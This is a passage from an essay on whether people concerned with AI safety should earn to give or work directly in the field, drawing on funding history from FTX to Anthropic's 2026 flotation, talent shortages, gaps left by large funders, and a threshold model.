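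Good Ventures and the founders of FTX accounted for about $39 billion of the $46 billion. Todd warned that FTX's value "could easily fall 80%", and the company went bankrupt in November 2022.

*Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a post from July 2023, said that AI safety had become short of money. For years grantmakers had found too few promising projects to fund, but within a month or two this had reversed, and one recent grant round had attracted far more promising applications than it could fund. A commenter blamed FTX, whose founders had funded projects generously and so encouraged many people to join the field. When the company failed, some grants never arrived, and the newcomers were competing for the remaining money.

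The post relied mostly on word of mouth, and not everyone agreed with it. Staff at Coefficient Giving had told another commenter that they were mainly short of people to assess grants.

Even so, funding changed much faster than anyone could retrain. Some people who left well-paid jobs in 2022 to start AI safety projects soon found grants much harder to get, while those who had kept their jobs could donate more. The post also warned that anyone who committed to earning to give because of the 2023 shortage was betting that the shortage would last. A 30-year career will probably span several such reversals, so the resource that is scarce at the start is a poor guide to what will be scarce later. Donors who save are partly protected, because they can hold money back when a field has plenty and donate it when funds run short.

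### Money and people in 2026

Coefficient Giving increased its grants for technical AI safety from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and expected to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures into AI grants of all kinds in 2026. The entries in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a summer 2026 list of the field's main funders, add up to about $550 million given in 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected in 2026. Many entries are estimates, and the totals count some money twice because funders also give to one another.

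Spending this money requires grantmakers, who find, assess and recommend projects for a donor to fund. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in size in about a year, but still had only three grant investigators in late 2025. Its grants grew roughly in proportion, and the team says the good done per dollar stayed about the same. This suggests that the smaller team had been missing projects as good as those it funded. The organisation expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and says that when it hires one fewer grantmaker, the money usually stays in an account for another year.

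One reader found this hard to believe and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Coefficient Giving replied that a group might want less of its money to come from a single funder, might still be waiting for a review, or might have good uses for the money that fell short of Good Ventures' standard. In the first two cases, an outside donor can provide something Coefficient Giving can't.

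Coefficient Giving estimates in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that perhaps most activities that would help AI safety have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications.

AI safety is short of experienced operations staff, grantmakers, and senior researchers who can supervise newcomers, but not of people in general. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) reviewed about three years of writing on hiring in the field. There are only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide. Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026, and many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. General roles often attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's expectations.

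Zurek found no solid data on whether the field lacks founders or leaders, and almost nothing public about hiring in policy. Much of her evidence comes from a few organisations, including Coefficient Giving, and she had been in the field for only four months.

Her findings weaken the simplest version of the objection, that people should do the work themselves because money is plentiful. An experienced manager who moves into AI safety may relieve a serious shortage, but a new graduate competes with thousands of others for a few places. Someone who can't get a job in the field has a low *w*, even if the field badly needs people.

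### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, went public on November 19, 2026. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. That is about 60 times what the listed AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. If a tenth of it went to AI safety, it would cover about six years of giving at that rate.

Little of this money is available yet. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that most employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and that the founders may have to wait up to a year. The company's filing describes the founders' pledges as expressions of intent that are not legally binding. The employees' pledges were worth about $23 billion at $95 a share, and the company adds up to three shares for each one they give. Some of these shares will go into donor-advised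 funds, which have no deadline for paying out.

These sums depend on the share price. The stock opened at $111.50 on its first day and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. *Fortune* reported in December that the stock had since fallen below the $83 offer price and then risen to about 45 percent above it.

Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Pollard (2026) found in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that nonprofits in global health and animal welfare were also preparing for new donors. The US Treasury Secretary said that at least one founder would give to a savings programme for American children. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects people made rich by AI to give with unusual urgency, but notes that few technology executives have given away most of their wealth.

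Other causes may also become crowded. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for such work. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* points out that Coefficient Giving conceded an extra dollar directed by GiveWell would do less good than in recent years. The post adds that both organisations now depend on the same volatile source of money. If AI shares crashed and programmers at AI companies lost their jobs, a doctor who earns to give would still have a salary to donate from.

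### Gaps that large funders leave

In 2016, a year after calling for fewer people to earn to give, MacAskill warned the movement not to overcorrect. He argued that Good Ventures and other large funders might change their priorities, and that independent donors would be a hedge against this. A donor might also already disagree with those funders about how much money a cause can use. MacAskill disclosed that he ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, which depended partly on such donors.

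In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, Todd (2024) estimated that Good Ventures provided more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety, but noted that it had stopped supporting several kinds of work. These included many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be sentient, and groups linked to the rationalist community, an online movement concerned with clear reasoning and AI risk. Todd guessed that the affected groups had access to only about a quarter of the available money. He also estimated that, in a grant round he had advised on, they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as cost-effective as other groups to get funding.

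In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving estimates that the gifts it recommends to outside donors are typically 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as marginal AI safety funding from Good Ventures, its main partner. Some of these gifts are outside Good Ventures' scope. Others go to policy groups whose influence depends on who funds them, such as European groups that need European funders. Many grantees also want less than half of their money from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give another dollar.

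Todd's estimate supports the same conclusion, but Coefficient Giving was judging its own recommendations in an article meant to attract donors. It was also addressing people who give at least $250,000 a year, and few people who earn to give can give that much. The estimate predates the Anthropic money, which may fill some of these gaps.

Large funders have a harder time filling funding gaps in politics. Private foundations can't contribute to election campaigns and face tight restrictions on funding lobbying. American law also limits how much each person can give directly to a candidate, so a billionaire can't replace many smaller donors. No such limit applies to donations to advocacy groups, and Anthropic alone gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

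Abraham Rowe argues in *A robust earning to give ecosystem is better for EA* that ordinary donors also matter because they make charities less dependent on a single large funder. A charity that needs $1 million could raise $850,000 from one funder, but might close if that funder changed its mind. Most charities couldn't realistically find 40,000 people to give $25 each, but they could manage a hundred people giving $10,000 each, and could survive losing several of them. Rowe adds that having many donors would spread power more widely than relying on a few grantmakers.

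Rowe imagines 5,000 more people giving $20,000 a year, which would raise $100 million. That is a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to move into AI in 2026, so his case depends more on who controls the money than on how much there is. Finding that many donors would also be ambitious, since Todd counted only about 7,400 active members of the movement in 2021, and most of those earning to give donate much less than $20,000 a year.

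Mid-sized donors also have to find the gaps. *Imma's shortform* describes trying to be such a donor with no expertise and only the free time left by a full-time job in an unrelated field. Giving through a fund would save that time, but it would return the decision to a small group of grantmakers, which Rowe wants to avoid.

### What a crowded field does to the threshold

The figures below are only an illustration of how much these gaps matter, and use the model's base case with *w* at 0.6. Suppose a dollar would have done as much good in AI safety as in the donor's old cause, but new donors double AI safety's funding first. If that halves the value of the next dollar, *m* is 0.5.

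| AI safety funding | The donor's gift | *m* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Ordinary | 1 | 0.90 |
| Doubled | Ordinary | 0.5 | 1.03 |
| Doubled | Twice as good | 1 | 0.90 |
| Doubled | Five times as good | 2.5 | 0.65 |
| Tripled | Ordinary | 0.33 | 1.08 |
| Tripled | Twice as good | 0.67 | 0.98 |

When funding doubles, an ordinary donor loses the benefit of flexibility, and earning to give is better only if donations start out worth at least 3 percent more than the person's own work. A gift 1.2 times as good as an ordinary one is enough to bring *m* back to 0.6, the same as *w*. If gifts are 2 to 5 times as good, the range Coefficient Giving claims, donations need to start out worth only 90 to 65 percent as much as the person's own work.

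Crowding can do only limited damage in this model. Even if money became worthless after the change, the threshold would be 1.2, because the donor has a 50% chance of losing the value of half a career's donations.

The halving rule is a guess. The value of money could fall more slowly if new organisations create more uses for it, or faster if there is a shortage of grantmakers. The threshold also depends on the person's own prospects. With funding doubled and ordinary gifts, it is 1.11 for a manager whose *w* is 0.9, but 0.91 for someone whose *w* is 0.2 because they struggle to find work in the field.

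### Giving before the new money arrives

Donors can avoid some of the crowding by giving early. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, imagines that others will give his preferred charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. If he splits his own $200,000 evenly between the two years, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. Giving it all this year instead raises this year's funding by 9 percent and lowers next year's by only 1 percent.

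He especially favours gifts that help organisations prepare to use more money later. He also warned that Anthropic could fail, its flotation could take years, or its employees might fund other things. A prediction market he cited gave a median date of June 2027 for the flotation, about seven months after it actually happened.

This advice conflicts with saving money to keep one's options open. *Earning to give may be the best option for patient EAs*, a response to a 2021 debate about the funding overhang, defends earning to give for people willing to wait a long time before donating. Under the halving rule, the second $100,000 in Kaufman's example does about nine times as much good this year as next. Ignoring investment returns, to do as much good by waiting, a donor would have to find a use for the money about nine times as good as the charity's work next year.

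That is a lot to expect from one year of learning if the money will go to AI safety anyway. Savings are more useful to a donor who expects to switch to a cause the new AI donors ignore, because a dollar there would keep much more of its value.
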